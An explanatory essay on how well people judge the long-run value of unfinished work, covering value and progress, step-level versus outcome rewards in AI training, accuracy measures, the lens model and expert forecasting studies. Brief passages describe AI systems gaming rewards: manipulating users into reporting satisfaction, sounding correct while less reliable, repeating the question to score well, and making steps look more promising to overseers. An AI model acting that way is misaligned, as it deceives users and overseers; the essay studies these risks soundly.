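# How accurately people judge the long-run value of unfinished work

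## What the long-run value of an intermediate step is, and why people judge it

People judge most work long before anyone knows how it will turn out. A reviewer approves a change to a program that colleagues will maintain for years. A funding panel scores an experiment nobody has run. A supervisor reads half a proof and tells the student whether to keep going. Each is judging an intermediate step, which is a part of a longer piece of work, judged before the work ends or its effects show. They want to know the step's long-run value, which is how much it changes the expected final result, given who will carry on from it.

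Psychologists, economists, doctors and software engineers have studied such judgments for decades, mostly in separate literatures. Developers now also use these judgments to train AI systems, which learn from scores that people or other AI systems give to single steps. The trained systems pick up the judges' mistakes as well as their good sense.

### Value and progress

A state is the work as it stands at some moment, and its value is the expected final result if a particular person or system continues from there. When the result is either success or failure, the value is the probability of success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. The value of a half-written solution is the probability that a given model, continuing from it, reaches the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned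 Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step in the same way and adds that the scorer sees only the problem and the steps so far. A human reviewer of unfinished work also sees only the task and the work done so far.

The progress of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. For example, a software project has a 0.50 chance of ending in a product that customers keep. An engineer spends a week on a refactoring, which reorganises the code without changing what the program is meant to do. The new structure will make the remaining features much easier to build, so the chance of success rises to 0.65, and the progress of the step is 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15. But two screens are still half-converted on Friday, and the demonstration to the client goes badly. Anyone who judged the step by that demonstration would wrongly conclude that it had lowered the project's value.

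Value and progress can rank the same steps in opposite orders. Setlur and colleagues give a case in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, taken from a different position, raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps only the two positions with the highest value retains the harmful step, because it started from a strong position, and discards the helpful one. The same thing can happen in a portfolio review. A project whose chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.75 still outranks one that has just risen from 0.30 to 0.50, so a manager who rewards the higher number rewards the engineer whose project got worse instead of the one whose project improved.

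The value before a step already accounts for what the team was likely to do next. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on scoring AI agents that shop on websites and play simple games, defines the value of a state as the average chance of success across the actions the agent might choose there. A team's typical step therefore brings no progress, because the starting value already included it. The refactoring earns +0.15 because the team might well have skipped it. Reviewers may be right to give good marks for competent routine work, but those marks measure something other than progress.

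### Correct, good-looking, or nearer to success

The refactoring looks bad, but it is correct, in that the program is meant to do what it did before, and it brings success nearer. These are three separate judgements, and raters easily confuse them, not least because researchers' instructions often combine them. In *ToolComp* (2025), a test of AI systems that use several software tools in a row, annotators marked a step "Correct" if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, so one label covered both truth and usefulness. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, which could be either a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo before reaching the right answer. A true but pointless remark is neither, so it would not count as a major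 mistake.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried to separate correctness from progress. Their labelers judged about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions. The labeling instructions define a "neutral" step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to check, and a "positive" step as one that also moves towards the solution. Elsewhere, the paper describes "neutral" as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid, so the distinction was not perfectly consistent. It mattered in practice, though. In the first phase, solutions were built by adding one acceptable step after another, and many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress towards a solution".

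When Lightman and colleagues turned the step labels into scores for whole solutions, the best of the four scoring rules they tried counted neutral steps as positive, so the scores no longer distinguished the two. This was reasonable for their purpose, because they were picking the right solution out of many complete ones, and a slow step does little harm once the solution has reached the answer. Someone deciding what to do next still needs to tell neutral steps from positive ones.

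Conversely, wrong steps can still lead to success. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on grade-school word problems using only the correctness of final answers, then had people check the reasoning behind its right answers. About 12.4% of those answers rested on at least one wrong step. That share falls to 2.1% if both raters had to agree on the error and rises to 22.8% if one rater was enough, which suggests that judging whether a step is correct is not trivial even in grade-school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues expect final answers to be a better guide to the reasoning in mathematics than in other fields, because a false step in mathematics usually hurts the final answer. Elsewhere, bad conduct may improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction.

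In many kinds of work, a step can hardly be called correct or incorrect in itself, because its value depends on where it leads. Xi and colleagues point out that an agent browsing the web can click the wrong button and go straight back, losing only a few seconds. To post a comment, it may also have to leave the page, log in elsewhere, and return, so a step that looks like a detour can be necessary.

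The remaining basis for judgment is surface cues, such as length, polish and a confident tone, which a judge can see on inspection but which may or may not go with later success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a scorer rewards steps for being plausible instead of valid, the system in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The danger is probably greatest where usefulness is hard to see. *PRO-Step* (2026) suggests how hard that can be. It reports an audit in which a stronger AI model checked another model's step labels for AI systems that search for documents and then answer questions. Agreement was measured with kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on whether an answer was right, but only 0.12 on whether a piece of reasoning added useful new information. The second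 number deserves caution because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit and the auditor was a model, not a person.

### Who carries on

Every value in the examples so far depends on which person or system continues the work. Suppose someone proposes moving the project to a database that one team has run for years and another team has never used. The move might raise the first team's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.65, but it could easily lower the second team's to 0.40. A panel that scores the proposal without asking who will carry it out can't be right about both teams.

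*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) distinguishes whether a formal proof exists, which depends only on the starting statement and the rules, from how likely a particular prover is to find one within a given limit on effort. A prover may therefore have almost no chance of proving a statement even though a proof exists. In ordinary projects, deadlines and money set that limit.

The strongest available continuer does not give the fairest measure of a step's value, as Setlur and colleagues show. A simple way to make a solver stronger is to give it more attempts and a perfect checker. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises the chance of success for a single attempt from 0.10 to 0.25. With 50 attempts, the chance rises only from about 0.995 to nearly 1, so the step seems to add almost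 nothing.

| Who continues | Value before | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.68 | +0.34 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

A step barely changes the chance of success if the continuer is so strong that it would have succeeded anyway, or so weak that it fails from everywhere. In the experiments of Setlur and colleagues with a small language model, measuring progress with a best-of-4 continuer guided the search for solutions better than using best-of-2 or best-of-32. For their largest model, a weaker model was more useful for measuring progress than the model itself. They also tried rewarding value as judged by strong continuers, without subtracting the value before the step. The model in training learned to restate the question over and over, which makes sense if the continuer can solve the problem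 from any starting point.

A brilliant reviewer may make the same error. If she could finish the job from either draft, the two may look equally good to her, even though the junior colleague who has to finish it could do so from only one of them.

### Outcome reward and approval reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to take highly rewarded actions more often. Developers can use an outcome reward, which depends on the final result, such as whether code passes its tests, an answer is correct, or a customer stays. They can also use an approval reward, which is an overseer's judgment of a step when it is taken and doesn't depend on later results.

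Outcome rewards are hard to dispute when the result is easy to measure, but they give little information about which step deserved the credit. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes the common approach, in which the system makes a group of attempts at one task and each attempt earns credit according to how its result compares with the rest of the group. Setlur and colleagues note that this kind of reward discourages every step of a failed attempt, including the good ones. Good steps still earn more credit than bad ones over enough attempts, but the refactoring would need many. Telling a 65% success rate from a 50% one at the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm, an 80% chance of catching a real difference) takes roughly 170 projects with the refactoring and another 170 without it. Few firms run 340 comparable projects, and even fewer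 would wait years for the last of them to finish.

People judge intermediate steps mainly because some results have no reliable and complete measure. Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where such a measure exists and process feedback otherwise. A chip layout has measurable power consumption and area, so nobody needs to grade the designer's individual moves, which would take detailed expertise. A research agenda has no comparable measure. The two kinds of feedback can also be combined. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* adds a judgment of each step to the credit from outcomes, so that results can still correct the errors of a judge who is often wrong.

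Training on approval alone removes that correction. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI systems in this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA replaces the expected later rewards with the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, or judged progress. What happens afterwards doesn't change the reward for the step. If the overseer marks the refactoring down because of Friday's demonstration, the system learns to avoid refactorings, and keeps avoiding them however many refactored projects succeed later.

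So the judge becomes the training process's only source of foresight. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the system can therefore miss good moves that the judge doesn't recognise. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so a system that learned from their approval would have had no reason to play it. In return, the method protects against long plans that score well on a flawed measure of success but that no human would endorse if they understood them. Under pure approval, such a plan gets no extra reward. The system still has an incentive to make a single step look more promising to the overseer than it is, and the method's only defence against that is the overseer's own accuracy.

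Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets, research teams and other AI systems as possible sources of approval, so the overseer need not be one person. They also consider who the overseer should assume will finish the task. An overseer can ask whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is safer but restrictive, because it rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out. Or the overseer can assume that the AI system will continue, and must then guess what that system can do.

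### What counts as evidence

To test whether judges have foresight, researchers have to record the judgments before the outcome exists and compare the two afterwards, because people who already know a result tend to feel that they saw it coming (hindsight bias). Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* quotes the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt on how this bias distorts social science, where researchers usually rate a finding's novelty after reading it. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, 2019) proposes collecting predictions before a study runs and comparing its result with the average expert prediction. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) does this for 100 projects.

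Most of the step labels described above fail this standard. Lightman and colleagues' labelers knew the correct final answer to each problem, and Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a full reference solution. This was a reasonable way to get clean training data, but the labels don't show how well the same people would have judged the steps without the answer.

Researchers usually report agreement instead of accuracy. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. Uesato and colleagues dropped the work of annotators who disagreed too often with others. In *PRO-Step*, the research team's own labels for 50 attempts matched the labelling model's 84% of the time. But judges can agree because they share a mistake. If five reviewers all watch the Friday demonstration and wrongly mark the refactoring down, they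 agree perfectly but are all wrong. Auditing researchers have long treated agreement and accuracy as separate quantities. Davis (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, studied how they relate in a task where auditors' accuracy was known to be modest. Disagreement is more informative because it sets an upper limit on accuracy. If two judges differ on 30% of yes-or-no cases, their average accuracy can't exceed 85%, since at least one of them is wrong each time they differ.

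Even checking a forecast recorded in advance against the outcome tests only part of what someone needs to judge a step. A project with a 0.65 chance of success fails about one time in three, so a single outcome can't show whether the forecast was accurate, and forecasts have to be compared with outcomes over many cases. Those outcomes are evidence about the value of the state, the 0.65, but they don't reveal the 0.50 chance the project would have had without the refactoring, because nobody ran that project. To test a judgment of progress, someone has to continue the work both with and without the step, or compare enough similar cases of each kind.

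## How the accuracy of these judgments is measured

Once researchers have recorded some forecasts and waited for the outcomes, they have to choose a way of comparing the two, and the choice can change the verdict on a judge. Suppose an engineer estimated the chances of five projects before work on them began:

| Project | Forecast chance of success | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
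| A | 0.90 | Success | 0.01 |
| B | 0.70 | Success | 0.09 |
| C | 0.60 | Failure | 0.36 |
| D | 0.40 | Success | 0.36 |
| E | 0.20 | Failure | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

The engineer scores 0.172, where 0 is perfect and lower is better. That score is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of all cases that succeed. Three of the five projects succeeded, so someone who knew only the base rate and forecast 0.60 every time would score 0.24. The engineer's score is 28% lower.

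Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. With f̄ and ō as the two averages, the formula is:

r = Σ(f − f̄)(o − ō) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²]

For the five projects this gives 0.32 / √(0.292 × 1.2) = 0.54.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the judge gave the success the higher forecast. A tie counts as half. The table contains six such pairs, and the engineer got one wrong by rating C above D. The engineer's pairwise accuracy is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, while guessing would give 0.50.

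Kappa suits yes-or-no judgments. Say the engineer backs every project with a forecast above 0.50. That is right for A, B and E, so the observed agreement Po is 0.60. Someone who backed three of the five at random would agree with the outcomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the time, which is the chance agreement Pe. Then:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

So the same engineer looks good at ranking projects and barely better than chance at sorting them into winners and losers. (Five projects are far too few for a real verdict.)

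Suppose a more pessimistic colleague halves the engineer's forecast for each project. The correlation is still 0.54 and the pairwise accuracy still 0.83, because both measure discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. But the colleague's forecasts are poorly calibrated, since they are far below the rate at which projects succeed. The Brier score rises to 0.293, which is worse than repeating the base rate. A manager could use either forecaster to choose between two projects, but should prefer the engineer when deciding whether one project is worth its cost, because that decision requires accurate chances.

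### Right 76% of the time, and still worse than approving everything

The plain percentage of correct answers is easy to misread. Suppose a reviewer sorts 100 proposed code changes into good and bad, and 80 of the 100 would turn out well.

| | Would turn out well | Would turn out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 70 | 14 |
| Reviewer rejects | 10 | 6 |

She is right about 76 of the 100 changes. Someone who approved everything unread would be right about 80.

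Her judgments are still somewhat informative. Of the changes she rejected, 38% would have turned out badly, compared with 20% overall. A reviewer who rejected 16 changes at random would be right 70.4% of the time on average, so her kappa is (0.76 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.19, while approving everything has a kappa of 0. Her rejections prevent six failures but also block ten good changes, so the firm does better by following them than by approving everything if a failure does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as losing a good change.

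The percentage of correct judgments becomes less informative as failures become rarer. If 2% of changes cause a serious fault, someone who calls every change safe is right 98% of the time. A forecaster who gives every change a 2% chance of a fault has a Brier score of 0.0196, so even a useful warning can lower the score only slightly.

### Three sources of error

Psychologists use the lens model to study why a judge goes wrong, which none of these measures shows. Egon Brunswik developed it from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, originally to study perception. In the model, the judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues imperfectly related to it, as if looking through a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients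 from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between these estimates and the patients' scores on a standard intelligence test was 0.47.

For code changes, the cues might be the size of the change, the number of tests and the author's experience. A researcher records these for many changes, has a reviewer score each one, and waits to see how they turn out. The researcher then fits two linear formulas to the same cues, one to predict the outcomes and the other to predict the reviewer's scores. The lens model equation connects the two formulas to the reviewer's accuracy:

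r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcomes, or how strongly they correlate with the predictions of the first formula.
- Rs is the reviewer's consistency, or how strongly the scores correlate with the predictions of the second formula.
- G is the fit of the cue weights, or how strongly the predictions of the two formulas correlate with each other. It equals 1 if the reviewer weights the cues in the same proportions as the formula for the outcomes.
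- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above 0 if the reviewer picks up something real that the researcher didn't record, such as news that the author is about to leave the firm, or if the reviewer correctly combines cues in a way that a linear formula misses.

With G = 0.8, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, the second term of the equation is zero and r = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34. If scores and outcomes together follow a normal distribution, a judge with correlation r ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This reviewer would pick the better of two changes about 61% of the time.

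Accuracy is low because the outcomes are hard to predict and the reviewer weights the cues wrongly and inconsistently. Perfect consistency alone would raise r to 0.48, and perfect weights alone would raise it to 0.42. Both together would raise it to 0.60, the maximum for anyone using only these cues linearly. Extra knowledge could also help. Raising C from 0 to 0.2 would add 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.11 to the reviewer's correlation.

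A low Re may mean that chance decides the outcomes, or that the researcher recorded the wrong cues. A low Rs may mean that the reviewer is inconsistent, or that the reviewer consistently follows a rule that isn't linear, such as rejecting any change without tests, however small. Asking the reviewer to score the same changes twice tests consistency more directly. Because the equation is based on correlations, it doesn't detect poor calibration, so the gloomy colleague and the engineer would get identical results.

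### What lens model studies have found

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled about five decades of lens model studies in their working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), which covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgments. The journal version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and draws the same broad conclusions. In the working paper, judgments correlated with outcomes at 0.55 on average. The components averaged 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C, so no single source of error dominated overall. Correlations varied widely across tasks, though, from −0.06 to 1.00, and accuracy was more closely related to G, the fit of the cue weights, than to Re, the predictability of the outcomes.

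The average correlation of 0.55 probably overstates how accurately people judge unfinished work. Most of the tasks were done in laboratories, and many had only two or three cues. The average G was 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues, compared with 0.88 in the simpler ones. Most tasks also let people practise, typically over about a hundred trials. In tasks without practice, the average correlation was only 0.44. Those tasks were also less predictable, but practice still made a difference after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for that. Few people who assess research agendas get to make the same kind of judgment a hundred times and learn the answers.

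Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling judges the outcomes improved their accuracy, but telling them how the cues relate to the outcomes helped them weight and apply the cues better. Experts were no more accurate than novices (0.49 against 0.56, a difference that was not statistically significant), but their tasks were also less predictable. After allowing for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found the experts more consistent but no better at weighting cues. The experts' C was also higher (0.17 against 0.03), which suggests that they used information missing from the researchers' formulas. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, so the value of expertise remains uncertain.

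Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated how much inconsistency reduces accuracy by replacing each judge with a linear formula fitted to that judge's own scores. The formula keeps the judge's weights, good or bad, but applies them the same way every time. Using such a formula is a simple case of mechanical prediction, or prediction by a fixed rule. The formulas' estimated correlation with the outcomes averaged 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges themselves. This estimate may favour the formulas because they were not tested on new cases.

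Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. The judges in their 31 studies were therefore in a situation closer to that of most reviewers, and the average correlation was lower, at 0.39. It ranged from 0.22 in psychology, where several tasks involved predicting violence, to 0.50 in business. But the business figure combines 0.63 for students with 0.36 for experts, who mostly had different tasks, so it should not be read as the accuracy of experienced managers.

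### Noisy outcome measures

Even a judge who foresees the true result perfectly will look mediocre if researchers measure the result badly. Statisticians call this attenuation. Its size depends on reliability, which is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the judgments × reliability of the outcome measure)

Suppose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.30 with customers' ratings of the finished product. A second customer survey would give somewhat different answers, so suppose also that the ratings have a reliability of 0.60. Correcting for the noise in the ratings gives a correlation of 0.30 / √0.60 = 0.39. The reviewers' scores are noisy too. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann cite an average reliability of 0.78 when professionals judge the same cases again. Correcting for both sources of noise gives 0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.78) = 0.44.

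The reviewers' actual scores would correlate at 0.39 with a perfect measure of the result, and at 0.44 if the scores were also free of noise. Anyone who uses the scores to fund projects or train an AI system gets that noise too, so 0.39 is the relevant figure. When Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected for measurement error in both the judgments and the outcomes, and for the information lost when a study turned a graded scale into two categories, their average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.45. Because their correction removes noise that users of the judgments still get, and because they had to assume some of the reliabilities, 0.45 is a rather generous estimate of the accuracy those users can expect.

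Corrections of this kind don't help if the judgment and the outcome concern different things. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann give the example of a doctor who judges whether a patient has cancer, while the researchers check only whether anyone detected a tumour. If the doctor correctly says the patient has cancer but no tumour is detectable, the researchers count the judgment as wrong. Researchers may make the same mistake if they ask reviewers whether a program will be easy to maintain but check only how many users it attracts.

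### Only approved work gets carried out

Organisations rarely carry out work that their reviewers rejected, so they usually don't learn whether it would have succeeded. The reviewer who was right about 76 of 100 changes approved 84 of them, and 70 of those turned out well. Her firm can see that 83% of the approved changes succeeded, but it can't know that 10 of the 16 rejected changes would have succeeded too.

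When judges give scores instead of a yes or no, researchers can compare the scores of approved projects with their results, but approval has removed most of the variation in the scores. This is range restriction. Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of the scores among approved projects divided by their spread among all projects. If approval depends only on the score, and the relation between scores and outcomes is linear with equal scatter throughout, then:

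r among approved = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose a panel's scores would correlate at 0.50 with the results if every proposal went ahead, but the panel funds only the top 20%. If the scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation among the funded projects is about 0.47 times that among all proposals, and the correlation among the funded projects falls to 0.26. Someone who saw only those projects might conclude that the panel had little foresight, because the lower-scoring proposals had already been excluded.

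Researchers can run the formula backwards to recover the 0.50, but only if they know how widely the scores varied among all the proposals. The correction also fails if approval depended on more than the score. For example, a panel may fund a low-scoring proposal because a member knows that the team is exceptional. The low-scoring projects that are funded are then unusually strong in ways the scores don't measure, so the scores may appear useless or even misleading among the funded projects.

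### Approval that causes success

Approving a project can also help it succeed, which makes the approval seem a more accurate prediction than it was. Suppose 200 research proposals are equally promising and a panel funds 100 of them at random. The money, equipment and attention help, so 50% of the funded projects succeed, compared with 30% of the others. Approval then correlates with success at 0.20, but only because the funding helped, so the correlation is not evidence that the panel can recognise a good proposal. A high score may have a similar effect without any money, if it encourages the team or attracts better engineers. The bias is worse if the manager who approved a project later rates its success.

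A correct warning can look wrong because people acted on it. For example, a reviewer says that a design will fail under heavy load, the team rewrites it, and the system holds up. The warning then looks mistaken when compared with the outcome, even if the original design would have failed.

Researchers can prevent much of this by keeping the scores secret from everyone who funds or does the work. Where that is impossible, they can compare high-scoring and low-scoring projects that received the same funding, but the range of scores will again be narrow. A funder could avoid both problems by choosing some proposals by lottery, regardless of score, giving them all the same support and keeping the scores from the teams. However, some of the money would then go to proposals that the panel expected to fail.

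## Expert forecasts of experiments and social trends

Experiments with several treatments come close to such a lottery. Researchers who test 15 ways of motivating people try all 15 regardless of the forecasts, so no panel has removed the weak candidates beforehand, and the favourites gain no advantage from being approved. The forecasters know what the researchers did and to whom, and have to predict only the result. In that respect, their job is easier than that of someone who reads half a proof and has to guess what its author will do next.

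### Direction, ranking and size

A forecaster can predict whether a treatment will help or harm (its direction), which of several treatments will help most (their ranking), or how much each will help (their size). People can be good at one of these and bad at another. Suppose a gym tries three programmes, and two forecasters predict how much each will raise attendance:

| Programme | Actual rise | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | "Nothing works" |
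|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | 5% | 12% | 30% | 0% |
| Small rewards | 10% | 9% | 45% | 0% |
| Training partners | 15% | 14% | 60% | 0% |
| Average error (percentage points) | | 3 | 35 | 10 |

Both forecasters correctly predict the direction of every effect. B also ranks the programmes in the right order, while A wrongly ranks reminders above rewards. But B's average error is more than three times that of someone who predicts no effect for any programme. B's forecasts, like those of the pessimistic colleague who halved the engineer's, can help to choose a programme but shouldn't be used to set the budget.

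### Academics forecasting the effects of incentives

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested 15 treatments on online workers who did a dull button-pushing task. Some treatments paid a piece rate (a set amount for a given output), and others relied on psychology, such as telling workers that their score would be publicly visible (*SSC Journal Club*, a Slate Star Codex blog review of the study). DellaVigna and Pope collected forecasts of the results from 208 academic experts, and also from PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample.

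The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Part of this is arithmetic. For any set of forecasts of one number:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three experts forecast 80, 110 and 125 button presses a minute, and the workers manage 100. The squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Subtracting the variance of the forecasts, 350, leaves 25, which is the squared error of the average forecast, 105. That is smaller than any of the three experts' squared errors. Averaging helps here because the errors fall on both sides of the truth. If all three had forecast 120, the average would have been as wrong as each of them. The 96% therefore reflects how much the experts disagreed as well as how much they knew, and someone who consults only one expert should expect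 a larger error than the average forecast would have.

Experts' academic rank, citations, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with their accuracy. Experts did beat non-experts, but not when DellaVigna and Pope scored the forecasts by how well they ranked the treatments. A plausible explanation is that almost anyone can guess that better pay produces more effort, but experts knew better roughly how much more. DellaVigna and Pope also selected a group of non-experts by their effort, confidence and revealed ability, and this group beat the experts on forecasts not used in the selection. These findings surprised the forecasters.

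Anyone who wants to apply a published finding has to judge whether it will hold in a new setting. DellaVigna and Pope later changed the workers' demographics in some versions of the experiment and replaced the button-pushing with a coding exercise in others. The results stayed much the same. Before seeing them, 70 behavioural experts estimated how much the results would change. Chicago Booth's *Why experts are often bad predicting test results* quotes Pope as saying that the experts had "at best, a mixed record".

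The main pattern from the single dull task also appeared across DellaVigna and Vivalt's 100 projects. The average forecast was again quite predictive of the actual effect, academics were slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the project's own field made no difference. But forecasters overestimated the effects on average. This matters when planning a trial, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who expects twice the true effect will recruit about a quarter of the people required.

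This kind of error is fairly easy to correct if it is consistent. In the gym example, dividing B's forecasts by four cuts the average error from 35 points to 1.25, which is better than A's, and doesn't change the ranking. DellaVigna and Vivalt propose a similar correction, which shrinks the forecasts and gives more weight to accurate ones. But nobody knows how far to shrink a forecaster's predictions until enough earlier ones can be compared with outcomes.

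### Picking the best of 53 gym programmes

Such a correction doesn't help a forecaster who gets the ranking wrong. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katy Milkman, Angela Duckworth and their colleagues compared dozens of four-week programmes for getting gym members to exercise more. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. Shaywitz (2022), in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*, reports that the study had 61,293 participants in 54 conditions, with at least 455 people in each. About 45% of the programmes significantly raised weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one offered tiny rewards to members who came back after missing a workout.

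*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) examines forecasts of the same experiment. Ninety practitioners from behavioural science companies had predicted how much each of 53 programmes would raise attendance above that of a control group. The paper compares their predictions with a null model, which assumes that no programme raises attendance. Its title states its general conclusion.

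The null model was wrong about at least 45% of the programmes, but it can still have a smaller average error than the practitioners if they expected far too much, just as "nothing works" beats B in the table. It is also useless to a gym choosing between programmes, since it gives them all the same score. The judges' failure to pick the winners should worry a gym manager more than their loss to the null model, because that is what she would hire them to do.

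Some of that failure was probably due to noise in the measurements rather than poor judgment. With 54 conditions, an average group has about 1,135 people. Suppose weekly visits have a standard deviation of 2, and one programme produces 0.05 more visits a week than another. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/1,000) = 0.09, so the better programme comes out ahead only about 71% of the time. A judge who knew the true effects would therefore still be marked wrong on about 29% of such pairs. Programmes with similar effects are hard to rank even after the experiment, and the "best" of 53 usually comes first partly by luck. DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters had only 15 treatments, and differences in pay probably separated some of these more clearly.

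The judges also had to predict only what happened during the four weeks. After that, just 8% of the programmes still had a significant, measurable effect, although the programmes that had worked showed some carry-over as a group. A gym that wants members to keep exercising needs to know which effects will last, and it couldn't have learned that from even a perfect forecast of the first four weeks.

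### Social scientists against simple statistical models

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared social scientists' forecasts with those of several very simple models. Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran two tournaments on social trends in the United States during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The 12 trends included life satisfaction, support for each of the main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast each month of the following year. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the remaining six months using newer data.

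The organisers measured error relative to how much a trend normally moves:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecasts / average absolute month-to-month change in the past data

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is a team's average miss divided by the usual monthly change in past data. If support for a party usually moves by 0.5 points a month and a team's forecasts miss by 1.5 points on average, its MASE is 3. A score above 1 doesn't by itself show that a team forecast badly, because the forecasts ran many months ahead and the past data came from before the pandemic. Comparing the score with those of other forecasts for the same months is more informative.

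The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple methods that used no knowledge of society. One took the historical average, one continued the series as a random walk (each month equals the last plus a random step), and one extended a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists significantly beat all three methods on only one of 12 trends, openly stated gender bias about careers, and in the second they did so on five. For political polarisation in the second tournament, the straight line's error was about half the scientists'.

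Beating all three simple methods is a hard test, because nobody knows beforehand which one will suit a trend. The scientists beat the average performance of the three on three trends in the first tournament and seven in the second. Even so, we might expect people who study society professionally to beat simple methods by more. They weren't reliably better than the public either. A sample of 802 Americans received the same data as the first-tournament teams, and the scientists were significantly more accurate than this group on only four of the 12 trends.

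In the first tournament, the average MASE fell from 3.16 for the first six months to 2.59 for the last six, although one would expect forecasts to get worse the further ahead they reach. The way teams made their forecasts seems to explain this. Many stayed close to the latest data and predicted too little change. The pandemic then moved several trends sharply, but they later drifted back towards their old levels, which made some of the later forecasts accurate.

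New information improved the forecasts. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the MASE for the same final six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had data from the start of the pandemic. However, teams that revised their earlier forecasts did no better than teams that entered for the first time in November.

A team's forecasting method mattered somewhat more than its members. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's. Teams that modelled past data did beat the public, and simpler statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams with a member who had published on the trend were more accurate, which differs from DellaVigna and Pope's finding on field expertise. But this accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and experience of earlier forecasting competitions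 accounted for about 1%.

The Forecasting Collaborative argue that a yes-or-no forecast of a single event should be easier than a forecast of a trend, because it doesn't require saying how far or how fast anything will move. But they also note that experts often perform at chance level when they forecast specific political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts made this problem famous, and *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* cites his work as evidence that simple models often match experts in politics. So experts can struggle even when they don't have to predict the size of a change. Their measured accuracy also depends on which events they are asked about. They would score much better if the questions included very unlikely events, such as Switzerland invading France, which researchers have good reason to leave out.

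### Results in physics, biology and chemistry

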